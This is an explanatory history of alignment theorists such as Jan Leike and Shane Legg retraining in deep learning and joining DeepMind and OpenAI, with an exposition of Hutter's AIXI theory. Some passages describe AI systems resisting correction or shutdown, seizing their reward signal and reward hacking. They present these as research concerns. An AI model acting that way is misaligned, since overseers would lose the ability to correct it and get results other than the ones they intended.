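# Alignment theorists who retrained in deep learning to join AI labs

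## Two explanations of how alignment entered machine learning

During the 2010s, some people who already feared that advanced artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe took up deep learning, the method behind most of that decade's progress in AI, and went to work alongside the people building the systems. One of them, Jan Leike, started reading about the safety of advanced AI online around 2012, while studying for a master's degree. He then wrote a doctoral thesis proving theorems about an idealised agent that no computer could run, and soon afterwards was training neural networks at DeepMind, a laboratory in London. He recounts this in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019).

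Alignment theorists' moves into AI labs are relevant to how alignment became a branch of machine learning. By the end of the decade, DeepMind and its American rival OpenAI both had researchers whose job was to make AI systems pursue what people intend. People who already worried about the fate of humanity may have brought the subject into the field. Or machine learning researchers may have come to it on their own, because systems that fail in odd ways cause problems for anyone who builds them.

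### The argument behind the worry

The worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of tasks. Anyone who builds an optimising system has to state its goal in a form a machine can measure. This goal may differ from the intended one, and the difference matters when the optimiser is powerful. Leike described the outcome to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, as "you got what you specified but not what you wanted".

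OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awards points for passing over buoys along the track. The agent found a lagoon where the buoys kept reappearing, and it circled there collecting points without finishing the race.

A video-game boat going in circles does little harm. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) sets out the further premises needed to argue that a system with a bad goal could cause a catastrophe. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, a claim that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, so becoming more intelligent will not by itself lead a system to adopt a better goal. Some intermediate aims also help with nearly every final goal. A system can better achieve its goal if it stays switched on, keeps that goal and gathers resources, so a system with a bad goal has reason to resist correction.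 When two agents with conflicting goals share an environment and one is much more intelligent, that one will typically get its way. If the other is humanity, the result could be extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which is what writers on the subject mean by existential risk.

The argument had critics, several of whom Everitt and colleagues discuss. Eric Drexler held that AI development could reach superhuman ability through a collection of specialised tools, without any agent making long-term plans. Bostrom worried that people using such tools would have strong incentives to give them more general abilities. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, doubted that self-improving AI must outpace its makers, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last. A researcher could also accept the whole argument and still think of it as a problem for another generation.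 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had presented work at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and the 352 who answered gave a median date of 2061 for AI that does every task better than human workers.

### What alignment and reliability research study

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, especially when the system is very capable. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who had moved to OpenAI, gave a narrower definition that caught on. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines a system as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. By this definition, an assistant who buys apples for an operator who prefers oranges is still aligned if the assistant mistakenly believes the operator likes apples and is trying to help. Christiano conceded that the definition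 is very imprecise, partly because nobody quite knows how to apply a word like "intention" to an AI system. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he described the stereotypical bad case as a system that works toward a future full of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

Reliability research is the study of how to make machine learning systems behave dependably when inputs change, when someone attacks them, or while they are still learning. One standard problem is the adversarial example. An attacker can alter an image of a school bus so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a network that had classified it correctly now labels it an ostrich. Leike explained to Wiblin and Harris that an attacker without a copy of the network can train a separate one on the same data, find an alteration that fools it, and expect the same alteration to fool the original. Systems that learn by trial and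 error have other problems. They may do something irreversible while exploring, or perform well in one training run and badly in the next only because the random starting point differed.

Researchers disagree about how far the two subjects overlap. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides AI safety into robustness (staying within safe limits in unfamiliar settings), assurance (letting human operators analyse and understand the system) and specification (matching behaviour to the designer's intentions). Leike used the same three headings in 2019 and said that specification is basically what people mean by alignment, which makes alignment one part of engineering dependable systems. Christiano treats alignment as a question about a system's motives, so a system could pass every robustness test and still be pursuing the wrong goal.

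### Deep learning and the two laboratories

Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) explained that researchers design a network that can take the form of many different algorithms, depending on the data they feed it, rather than writing a new algorithm by hand for each problem, as in older programming. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, such as a game score, over time. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network inside that agent.

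Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general AI systems. Its early breakthrough was DQN, a program that learned Atari video games from only the screen pixels, the available moves and the score. DeepMind dates DQN's first mastery of Atari to 2013, but the *Nature* paper that made it famous appeared in February 2015. DQN stored its past play and trained on samples of it, a technique its designers call experience replay, and its performance fell badly when they turned this off. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that DQN beat earlier machine learning methods on 43 of 49 games, using the same network design and settings for every game, and scored above 75 per cent of a professional player's level in more than half of them. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball would bounce around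 behind the bricks. The same kind of search for points produced the circling boat, which counts as a fault rather than a success only because its designers intended something else.

OpenAI followed on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Donors including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the first few years. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly", but it described no programme of alignment research, and the founding members it listed were engineers and machine learning scientists.

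Researchers had long treated the board game Go as a grand challenge for AI. Between 9 and 15 March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. In *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) called Lee the best player of the previous decade. When Leike began reading about AI risk in 2012, he was unsure which technique might lead to AGI. Four years later, deep reinforcement learning was an obvious candidate, which gave anyone who feared AGI a new reason to learn it.

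### Recruitment and convergence

According to the recruitment account, people already worried about existential risk entered machine learning to work on it. A common history of the field fits this account. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, and treats *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, as the point where philosophical concerns became a technical agenda. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues sketch an individual's route: a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, and takes a job at a technology company building language models. The student is a hypothetical who approximates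 a real path, so the sketch doesn't show how many people took it, and the mention of language models sets it later than the careers of the mid-2010s. The recruitment account also fits descriptions of the two communities as separate, since if they were, someone had to move from one to the other. Leike said in 2019 that the machine learning community and the long-term safety community had historically been somewhat separate, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers worried about existential risk building their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia.

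According to the convergence account, machine learning researchers arrived at the same problems through work on reliability, without first adopting the existential-risk argument. Pushmeet Kohli, for example, had worked on machine learning, computer vision and game theory and been a director of research at Microsoft Research before he joined DeepMind around 2017 and took up robustness. *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) summarises his view by comparing AI to a bridge, which isn't left to a few specialist engineers to keep standing, because standing up is part of being a bridge.

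In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) make a similar but broader argument. They searched two databases for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", added others by following citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an agent will accept correction. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering. Their method favours this conclusion, because a search for "robust" will bring in reliability papers. The review also leaves out the forums where alignment researchers did much of their writing, as they acknowledge. A paper's topic also doesn't show what drew its author to the subject.

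People's careers can provide evidence for one explanation over the other, because the two lead to different expectations about four things that a person's history may show. One of these involves effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It has steered many people towards AI risk since the 2010s.

| What to check | If people came by recruitment | If people came by convergence |
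|---|---|---|
| Which came first, worry or skill | Concern about advanced AI precedes any work in deep learning | Machine learning skill comes first, and the concern comes later or never |
| Why the person moved | Deep learning looked like a path to AGI, and the person wanted to make AGI safer | Existing systems failed, or someone needed to deploy them safely |
| Whose problems they then worked on | Problems from alignment writing, such as agents that resist shutdown or tamper with their own reward | Problems from machine learning, such as adversarial examples, changed data and verification |
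| Who sought them out | Alignment organisations, effective altruist funders and advisers, or lab staff who shared the worry | Ordinary machine learning employers looking for research skill |

Publications and job histories usually show whether someone began worrying about AI before or after learning machine learning. Motives are harder to check because they rest on testimony, and people on both sides came to talk alike. Leike, who arrived through the worry, told his 2018 interviewers that AI and AI safety are not two different things, and Kohli could have said the same. How people describe the work once they are doing it is therefore poor evidence of how they came to it.

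It can also be hard to tell where a problem originated, because by 2016 research agendas combined problems from alignment and from reliability research. The five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* are negative side effects, reward hacking (the circling boat), scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift, which means coping with data unlike the training data. A reliability researcher might have listed the last two without thinking about AGI. Everitt and colleagues compared agendas from nine sources and found safe exploration and distributional shift on the lists of both DeepMind and the OpenAI group, though DeepMind's list also included self-modification and safe interruption. Everitt and colleagues also remark that in a 2017 Berkeley agenda, which covered adversarial learning and robust decisions, the connection to AGI had almost disappeared. Someone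 who worked on distributional shift could therefore have come from either field, while work on whether an agent will let people interrupt it more strongly suggests a background in alignment.

The four answers can also point to different explanations for the same person. An experienced machine learning researcher who changes topic after being frightened by *Superintelligence* fits the convergence explanation by having the skill first, but has the motive described by the recruitment explanation.

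### Who counts as a theorist who retrained

A person belongs in this history if there is evidence that they were concerned about advanced AI before they first worked on deep learning. The best evidence is a dated paper, post or job. A later recollection also counts, but it carries less weight. For example, the 2012 date for Leike's concern comes from an interview he gave in 2019.

The dividing line is deep learning rather than machine learning in general, because the wider term would exclude some of the people the question is about. Leike said in a 2018 interview that his doctorate was in machine learning. In 2019 he described it as an attempt to understand AGI from a high-level theoretical perspective. Both descriptions are fair, since the theory of reinforcement learning is part of machine learning and his work with neural networks came later. But counting his theorems as machine learning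 skill would make him look much more like a machine learning researcher who took up alignment.

The rule also has a built-in bias. It admits only people who worried about alignment before they learned deep learning, so all of them automatically pass the first of the four tests. A long list of such people would establish that recruitment happened, but not what share of the field it explains. Estimating that share also requires looking at the people the rule excludes and the borderline cases, where reclassifying a few people could change the result.

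Even Kohli, who does not seem to be a borderline case, is hard to classify. He said that he saw the importance of stress-testing AI systems only after he came to DeepMind, which fits the convergence explanation. He also said that the founders strongly supported this view and were clear that AI needed safe deployment. If one of those founders had started from the older worry about advanced AI, recruitment among the laboratory's leaders could have produced what looks like convergence among its staff.

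## Universal AI theory and the founding of DeepMind

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, did start from the older worry. He finished his doctoral thesis in June 2008, two years before co-founding the company, and closed its final chapter by asking whether building intelligent machines is a good idea. The thesis is mostly mathematics, and its subject is universal AI theory, the study of an idealised agent that can learn in any environment a computer could simulate. Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist with a background in physics, supervised the thesis. He had founded the theory around 2000 and named the agent AIXI.

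### How AIXI chooses an action

Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023) that AIXI starts with an extremely good predictor of sequences and adds search and a reward signal.

Ray Solomonoff worked out the predictor in the 1960s. Hutter explained the idea to Lex Fridman, in *Marcus Hutter*, with a sequence of a hundred 1s. Most people would expect another 1. A very short program that prints 1 for ever would produce this sequence, but so would a longer program that prints a hundred 1s and then switches to 0s. Solomonoff kept every program that fits the data and gave the shorter ones more weight. A program $p$ of $\ell(p)$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin once for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, points out that a program for the digits of π would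 be at least ten times as long as one that prints only 1s, so the digits of π start with far less weight.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this predictor learns quickly. If a computable rule generates the sequence, and the shortest program that specifies the rule is $K$ bits long, then the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each next bit add up to at most $\frac{\ln 2}{2}K$ over an infinite sequence. For a rule that takes 100 bits to specify, this limit is about 35.

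Solomonoff's method only makes predictions, so Hutter combined it with decision theory to define AIXI, an agent that also chooses actions. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI weighs programs that model the whole environment, including how it responds to the agent's actions.

Suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has seen so far, one 3 bits long and the other 5. (In the full theory infinitely many would fit.) Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each by their total, 5/32, gives 0.8 and 0.2, which work as probabilities. The agent has one choice left to make:

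| | Reward if the 3-bit program is right (0.8) | Reward if the 5-bit program is right (0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Action B | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |

AIXI takes action A. It would switch to B if B's reward under the 5-bit program rose above 4, so an unlikely explanation can determine the agent's action if it predicts a large enough reward. Legg keeps rewards between 0 and 1, but dividing all the rewards in the table by 3 would not change the choice.

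When more steps remain, the agent also has to work out what it would do after each thing it might see. In lightly simplified notation, Legg's formula for the action at step $t$ is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\;\lim_{m\to\infty}\;\sum_{x_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{x_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\big[\gamma_t r_t+\cdots+\gamma_m r_m\big]\;\xi(x_{t:m}\mid h,\,a_{t:m})$$

where the forecast $\xi$ comes from the weighted mixture

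$$\xi(x_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m})=\sum_{\nu\in E}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m}).$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $t$ is the current step and $m$ is the last step the agent looks ahead to. The limit pushes $m$ out to infinity.
- $a_t$ is the action at step $t$. $x_t$ is what the agent then perceives, made up of an observation and the reward $r_t$. The subscript $t{:}m$ means every step from $t$ to $m$, and $h$ is the history of all actions and perceptions before step $t$.
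- $\gamma_t$ is a discount, which fixes how much a reward at step $t$ counts. The discounts have a finite sum, so that the total cannot become infinite.
- $E$ is the list of all environments the theory allows, and $\nu$ is one of them. $\nu(x_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m})$ is the probability that this environment returns those perceptions in response to those actions. $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it.
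- $\xi$ is the agent's overall forecast. To get the forecast for the future given the history, divide the mixture's value for the whole sequence by its value for the history alone. This is the step that turned 1/8 and 1/32 into 0.8 and 0.2.
- $\sum$ adds up over every possible perception, $\max$ takes the value of the best action, and $\arg\max$ picks out the action that achieves it.

The sums and maxima alternate because the environment and the agent take turns. Legg describes the procedure as in effect a brute-force search through all possible futures.

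No computer can carry it out. The search would take too much computation, since with two actions and two perceptions at each step, looking 20 steps ahead already means more than a trillion futures. The weights can't be computed exactly even in principle. Finding the shortest program that fits some data requires running the candidates, and some of them never finish. No general method can tell a program that will never finish from one that is slow, so a shorter program that fits may still be running, however long one waits. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) gives this uncomputability as the model's major drawback.

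The theory can be approximated, though Legg wrote in 2008 that attempts to turn it into practical methods had produced a mere shadow of it. Four years later, in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) cited a program that had learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

### What the theory offered people who worried about AI

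In 2008 nobody had a generally capable AI system to experiment on. With AIXI, researchers could define one and prove things about its behaviour. Legg thought this had been the theory's main use until then.

In one of Hutter's examples, an agent faces two unmarked doors. One leads to a place with plentiful rewards and the other to a place with none, and the agent can never come back. AIXI has to guess. An agent that already knew the right door would do better, but it would fail if the two places were swapped, so no single agent can do well in both worlds. The problem comes from learning by trial and error, and more intelligence would not remove it. Eight years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discussed the same problem under the name "safe exploration".

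The formula also leaves out what the designers wanted the rewards to measure. By definition, AIXI would seize control of the reward signal if it expected more reward from doing so than from doing its task. OpenAI's circling boat later showed a mild version of this fault in a trained system.

Another attraction of the theory was that its practitioners talked about AGI at all. Hutter complained that most AI researchers avoided discussing intelligence and that machine learning researchers on the whole had no interest in general AI. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small non-profit that employed Eliezer Yudkowsky, was interested and listed one of Hutter's papers among its core readings. Nick Hay, a doctoral student with ties to the institute, was examining whether AIXI could help in studying the safety of intelligent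 machines. Legg wrote that he hoped his gentle introduction to the theory would draw more people into such work.

But AIXI is a poor model of some of the dangers that alignment writers care about. It exchanges signals with its environment from outside, so the mathematics can't represent people damaging, rewriting or switching off the agent. Its choices also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. If a different language swapped the lengths of the 3-bit and 5-bit programs, action B would win by 2.4 to 0.2. Legg told Patel that the choice of language was still unresolved, and Jan Leike later proved theorems about how much harm a bad choice can do. Hutter built the theory to define intelligence formally, not to study safety, and as late as 2012 he called the question of how AIXI might behave in human society "essentially unexplored terrain".

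### Legg's route to London

Legg had worked on the mathematics of Solomonoff's theory by 1997, and he formed his forecast of AGI a few years later. He told Patel that around 2001 he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, and accepted its claim that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He expected researchers to find algorithms that could use both, because such algorithms would become more and more valuable. He also worked out that in the 2020s it should be possible to train a system on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. From this he put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50 per cent. He was a software engineer at the time, according to TIME (2023), and took the forecast seriously enough to start a doctorate in 2003, at an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland. Swiss public research grants paid for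 the work.

Legg's thesis is the firmest evidence of when he became worried about AGI, because it is dated. He argued there that humans dominate the earth through intelligence, so a machine with far more of it would be enormously powerful and might bring either great wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He wrote that ethical debate had usually lagged behind technology, and that if people waited until intelligent machines seemed imminent, they would have no time left to think the problems through. He called the Singularity Institute perhaps the premier organisation working on these problems, but noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. Legg received a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars for his research, which bore the Institute's name.

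Legg told Patel that his worry about AGI safety went back well before DeepMind, and that he had known Dario Amodei since about 2005 and talked with him about the subject on and off. Amodei was later first author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. If Legg remembers correctly, people who would later lead safety work at rival laboratories were discussing the subject before either laboratory existed.

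After his doctorate, Legg moved to University College London as a postdoctoral researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. *Machine Super Intelligence*, an Upcoming notice for a public talk he gave in 2009, lists three topics: AIXI, what the brain can teach AI designers, and whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea.

Legg gave the talk on Halloween to about 50 people, and David Wood (2009) summarised its ending in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s, powerful desktop computers would be common, researchers would understand how the brain learns from reward, and they would have strong algorithms based on deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning. Many groups would then be building brain-like AI, and those with promising results would get time on the largest supercomputers. He expected there would still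 be no practical theory of how to make such systems safe. So he was already paying attention to deep learning, as a likely route to AGI and a reason for alarm.

### The 2009 dispute over how to build AGI

That year Legg also published a blog post on how he would fund safe AGI. It seemed to him, as an outsider, that the Singularity Institute thought AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could hope to produce anything safe. He thought betting everything on a single, tightly constrained design would almost certainly fail. He proposed a parent organisation, run like a venture capital firm, which would back several promising teams, drop those that stalled and take on new ones. General safety work would go on in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the organisation would concentrate on making that team's design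 as safe as possible.

The Institute's goal was what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, an AI that would remain safe for humanity however intelligent it became. Yudkowsky argued that the future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the goal system shaping it inherited human morals reliably and in detail. If so, making the leading design "as safe as possible" might not be nearly safe enough, since a system with most but not all human values could still ruin the future. The Institute's staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that they were still trying to lay the basic groundwork for a project to build Friendly AI, and expected to need millions for it only when they had the right groundwork and team. So Legg was broadly right that the Institute wanted to develop theory first and then start a project to build the AI. He may have overstated how exclusively it pursued that plan, because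 in 2008 it had put seed money into OpenCog, an open-source AGI project led by Legg's former employer Ben Goertzel.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. If Legg's Halloween forecast was right, other groups would build AGI before anyone had the theory the Institute was waiting for. Wood thought it would be very hard to shift researchers' effort from AGI to Friendly AI, since so many groups were working independently around the world. But Legg's parent organisation would be paying people to build AGI faster, which would leave even less time for the theory. Legg's plan made sense if AGI was coming soon anyway and safety researchers could do useful work only on a design they could see.

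### Hassabis, Thiel and the first money

In 2009 Legg met Demis Hassabis, another researcher at University College London. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, founded a video-game company that failed, and then earned a doctorate in neuroscience. DeepMind's third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had been friends with Hassabis since childhood.

The fullest account of the founding is Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for over thirty hours and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2026), also drew on Hassabis's rivals and detractors. Digitopoly's review says the book describes London as having plenty of technical talent but very few investors willing to fund such a long shot. The founders looked to America, particularly to Peter Thiel, who later became one of OpenAI's first donors. Thiel funded the Singularity Summit, a conference that the Singularity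 Institute organised. Legg knew about the conference, since his thesis mentions Thiel as a speaker at the Institute's 2007 event.

Accounts of how they reached Thiel differ in emphasis. According to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the Summit, and his lecture there was a pretext for one minute with Thiel. A review of Mallaby's book in the newsletter Millicosm gives Legg the larger role, saying that he brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel. The two accounts could both be true. If the review is right, Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of not building AGI until it was provably safe, helped one of the first companies founded to build it get funding.

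Thiel's reasons were probably different from Yudkowsky's. According to the magazine *1843*, he had told the 2009 Summit that a robot uprising was not his biggest fear. Another review of the book, on the forum LessWrong, reports that he was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because DeepMind was such a contrarian bet, and that by late 2012 he would put in no more because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gave money to work on existential risk, also invested, but later than some histories suggest. In a correction to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that his fund had missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. People worried about AI gave DeepMind introductions and some money, but Tallinn's stake and Thiel's motives don't support the idea that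 they founded it as a safety project. DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014 because it needed cash and computing power.

DeepMind did not follow Legg's 2009 plan either, since it was a single company rather than a fund with several teams. Hassabis, whom Mallaby describes as never part of the Singularity crowd, hoped to gather the best researchers into one project, an idea people sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. This was closer to the Institute's central coordination than to Legg's competing teams. That hope ended when OpenAI appeared in 2015. Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, heard its plans, and then, as Hassabis saw it, double-crossed him by backing a rival. There were now several teams, as in Legg's plan, but no parent organisation that could drop one or make the leader slow down.

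### A founder's view in 2011

In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, Legg gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. Asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity, he said the chance of this happening soon after human-level AI arrived might be 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and that nobody had a good estimate.

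The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI. Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because it was hard to make a human-level system safe in advance when nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how such a system would work. He thought some theoretical questions were worth pursuing, but that abstract analysis would be very shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI. Legg had spent years on AIXI, so this answer is strong evidence that he had changed his method. One could object that understanding AGI does not require building it, because researchers might study a range of possible designs and establish which are safe before making any. Legg's answer depends on the judgement that they would not learn enough that way.

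He also said that AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and carry what it learned from one game to another. DeepMind's Atari program DQN soon achieved much of the first part, though it learned each game from scratch.

Legg thought work on AI risk needed much more money, but he doubted money alone would help. He thought the larger obstacle was cultural, because serious study of the risks would stay on the fringe until researchers expected AGI in their own lifetimes. He also worried that once they did, companies or governments might panic in secret and start an arms race.

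### The employer's side of the table

Like others in this group, Legg worried about AI risk before he took up deep learning, but in other ways he fits the group badly. He helped to found a lab rather than being recruited by one, and he did not have to learn to train neural networks to get a job. DeepMind acquired its deep learning skill by hiring people who already had it, some of whom Legg knew. In his thesis he thanks Daan Wierstra and Alex Graves, colleagues in Lugano who later co-wrote DeepMind's first paper on DQN. Legg also knew more about practical learning systems than one might expect of a theorist, since one chapter of the thesis describes a reinforcement learning method that he programmed and tested himself.

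Legg influenced other people's careers by choosing whom to hire. He told TIME that he would often talk openly with job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it might pose, to "see how they react to it". Many found the subject "completely bonkers". He wanted people who were comfortable thinking beyond the current state of the art. Applicants could be comfortable discussing AGI without fearing it, so these interviews would not have filled the company with alignment researchers, but they could still spread the worry. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that her conversations with Legg made her worry about her children's future. She is an executive and only one case, but a machine learning researcher who joined for ordinary reasons could have picked up the concern in the same way.

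Recruiting people for safety work was harder, even though DeepMind had a founder who wanted to hire them and money to pay them. Legg told Patel that DeepMind made its first such hire in about 2013. That person had already published on AGI safety, but he would take the job only part-time because he feared that giving up work on AI capabilities would damage his career.

Legg later led DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety and co-wrote a 2017 paper on training agents from human preferences. He also came to see deep learning as continuous with his thesis. He told Patel that large language models are very good sequence predictors, which are the hard part of AIXI, and that search and goals still have to be added. When Patel asked whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for capabilities, Legg said he didn't know. He thought the company had made AGI safety more credible by publishing on it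 for years. He accepted that it had also accelerated capabilities, perhaps by a little, but believed others would soon have made most of the same discoveries. Because he is judging his own company, his admission that it sped up AI is stronger evidence than his estimate that the effect was small.

In 2019 Legg recruited Hutter, his former supervisor, to DeepMind. Legg became the company's chief AGI scientist in 2023, when it merged with Google's other main AI group, and Wikipedia's *Shane Legg* still listed him in that role in June 2026.

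## From theorems to deep reinforcement learning: Jan Leike and Hutter's other students

When Shane Legg brought Marcus Hutter to DeepMind in 2019, two of Hutter's doctoral students from Canberra, Jan Leike and Tom Everitt, already worked there. So did Laurent Orseau, a French theorist who had written papers with Hutter. All four had spent years proving theorems about AIXI and related agents before they joined DeepMind, a lab best known for deep learning, but only Leike gave up theory.

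### From software verification to AIXI

Leike studied mathematics and computer science in Freiburg, Germany, and worked on software verification, proving that programs behave as intended. One of his topics was termination analysis, the search for proofs that a particular program will eventually stop. AIXI is uncomputable because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop, so part of Hutter's theory was probably already familiar to him.

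He was unsure which technique would lead to AGI, which was also why he chose theory. He told the Future of Life Institute that he wanted to work on something general and "more timeless".

The Australian National University paid for Leike's doctorate with scholarships. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), he also thanked the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, for making it possible to run research workshops. MIRI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute all helped with his travel while he was still a theorist, and the last two became his next employers. He also thanked four fellow students for encouraging him to read more of LessWrong, the forum where much of the early writing on AI risk appeared. One of them was Daniel Filan, who later started the podcast AXRP.

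The thesis is the best dated evidence of Leike's concern. In its conclusion, he says the arrival of AI stronger than humans could be "the biggest event in human history", discusses existential risk at length, and admits that nobody knew how to solve the safety problems even in theory. He signed the thesis on 29 November 2016, and his first deep learning paper appeared the following year. His concern therefore predates his work on neural networks, even without his later recollection about 2012.

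### What he proved

Legg had left open which programming language to use when measuring the length of programs. For a system that only predicts, the choice hardly matters, because switching languages adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such limit, because an agent sees the results of its actions and may never find out about the actions it avoids.

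Their most vivid example is the dogmatic prior. (A prior is the set of weights an agent starts with.) Take any rule of conduct that a computer could follow, such as always pressing the left button. Imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the rule, and pays a reward of 0 for ever after the first departure from it. Leike and Hutter called this going to hell. They then chose a language in which hell has a very short program, so that it starts with weight 1/2 while all the ordinary possibilities share a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is any small number. Dividing each by the total gives the agent's beliefs:

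$$P(\text{hell})=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon},\qquad P(\text{no hell})=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the probabilities are about 0.99 and 0.0099. If the average reward is between 0 and 1, an agent that breaks the rule can expect at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1, which is just under 0.01. AIXI therefore keeps to the rule as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, however much better the alternatives really are. It never learns otherwise from experience, because while it obeys, it would see exactly the same things whether or not hell existed.

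This result also undermined Legg and Hutter's proposed measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by the rewards it earns across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Under a badly chosen language, AIXI scores close to the minimum, and any computable rule can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter admitted that a machine they had built for a related example was unnatural. But nobody had found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so the objection that nobody would choose such a language was hard to turn into a theorem.

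Leike's remedy was Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random, with the odds set by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then draws again. With the numbers above, about one draw in a hundred contains no hell. The agent is then free to break the rule, and the first reward it earns afterwards disproves the hell hypothesis. Leike proved that the expected future reward of such an agent converges to that of the best possible policy.

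For safety, this guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent only with the best policy available from its current position. If hell is real and the agent falls into it, no policy can earn any reward there, so the agent counts as optimal. To show that an agent's average loss per step shrinks towards zero, Leike had to assume an environment where the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Hutter's example of the two unmarked doors violates that assumption.

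His third main result came from a collaboration with MIRI. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so it cannot consider a world that contains a second AIXI, and neither can reason correctly about the other. Game theorists knew a more general version as the grain of truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had raised in 1993. Players learn to predict each other if each gives some probability to what the others actually do. The hard part is finding a large set of strategies that still contains the best responses to itself.

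Leike and his collaborators used a reflective oracle, which a program can query to find out whether some program, possibly itself, will output a 1 with more than a given probability. The oracle may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold. This prevents a contradiction when a program queries the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite. If such a program uses a threshold of one half and the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the program outputs a 1 with probability exactly one half, so the random answer was allowed.

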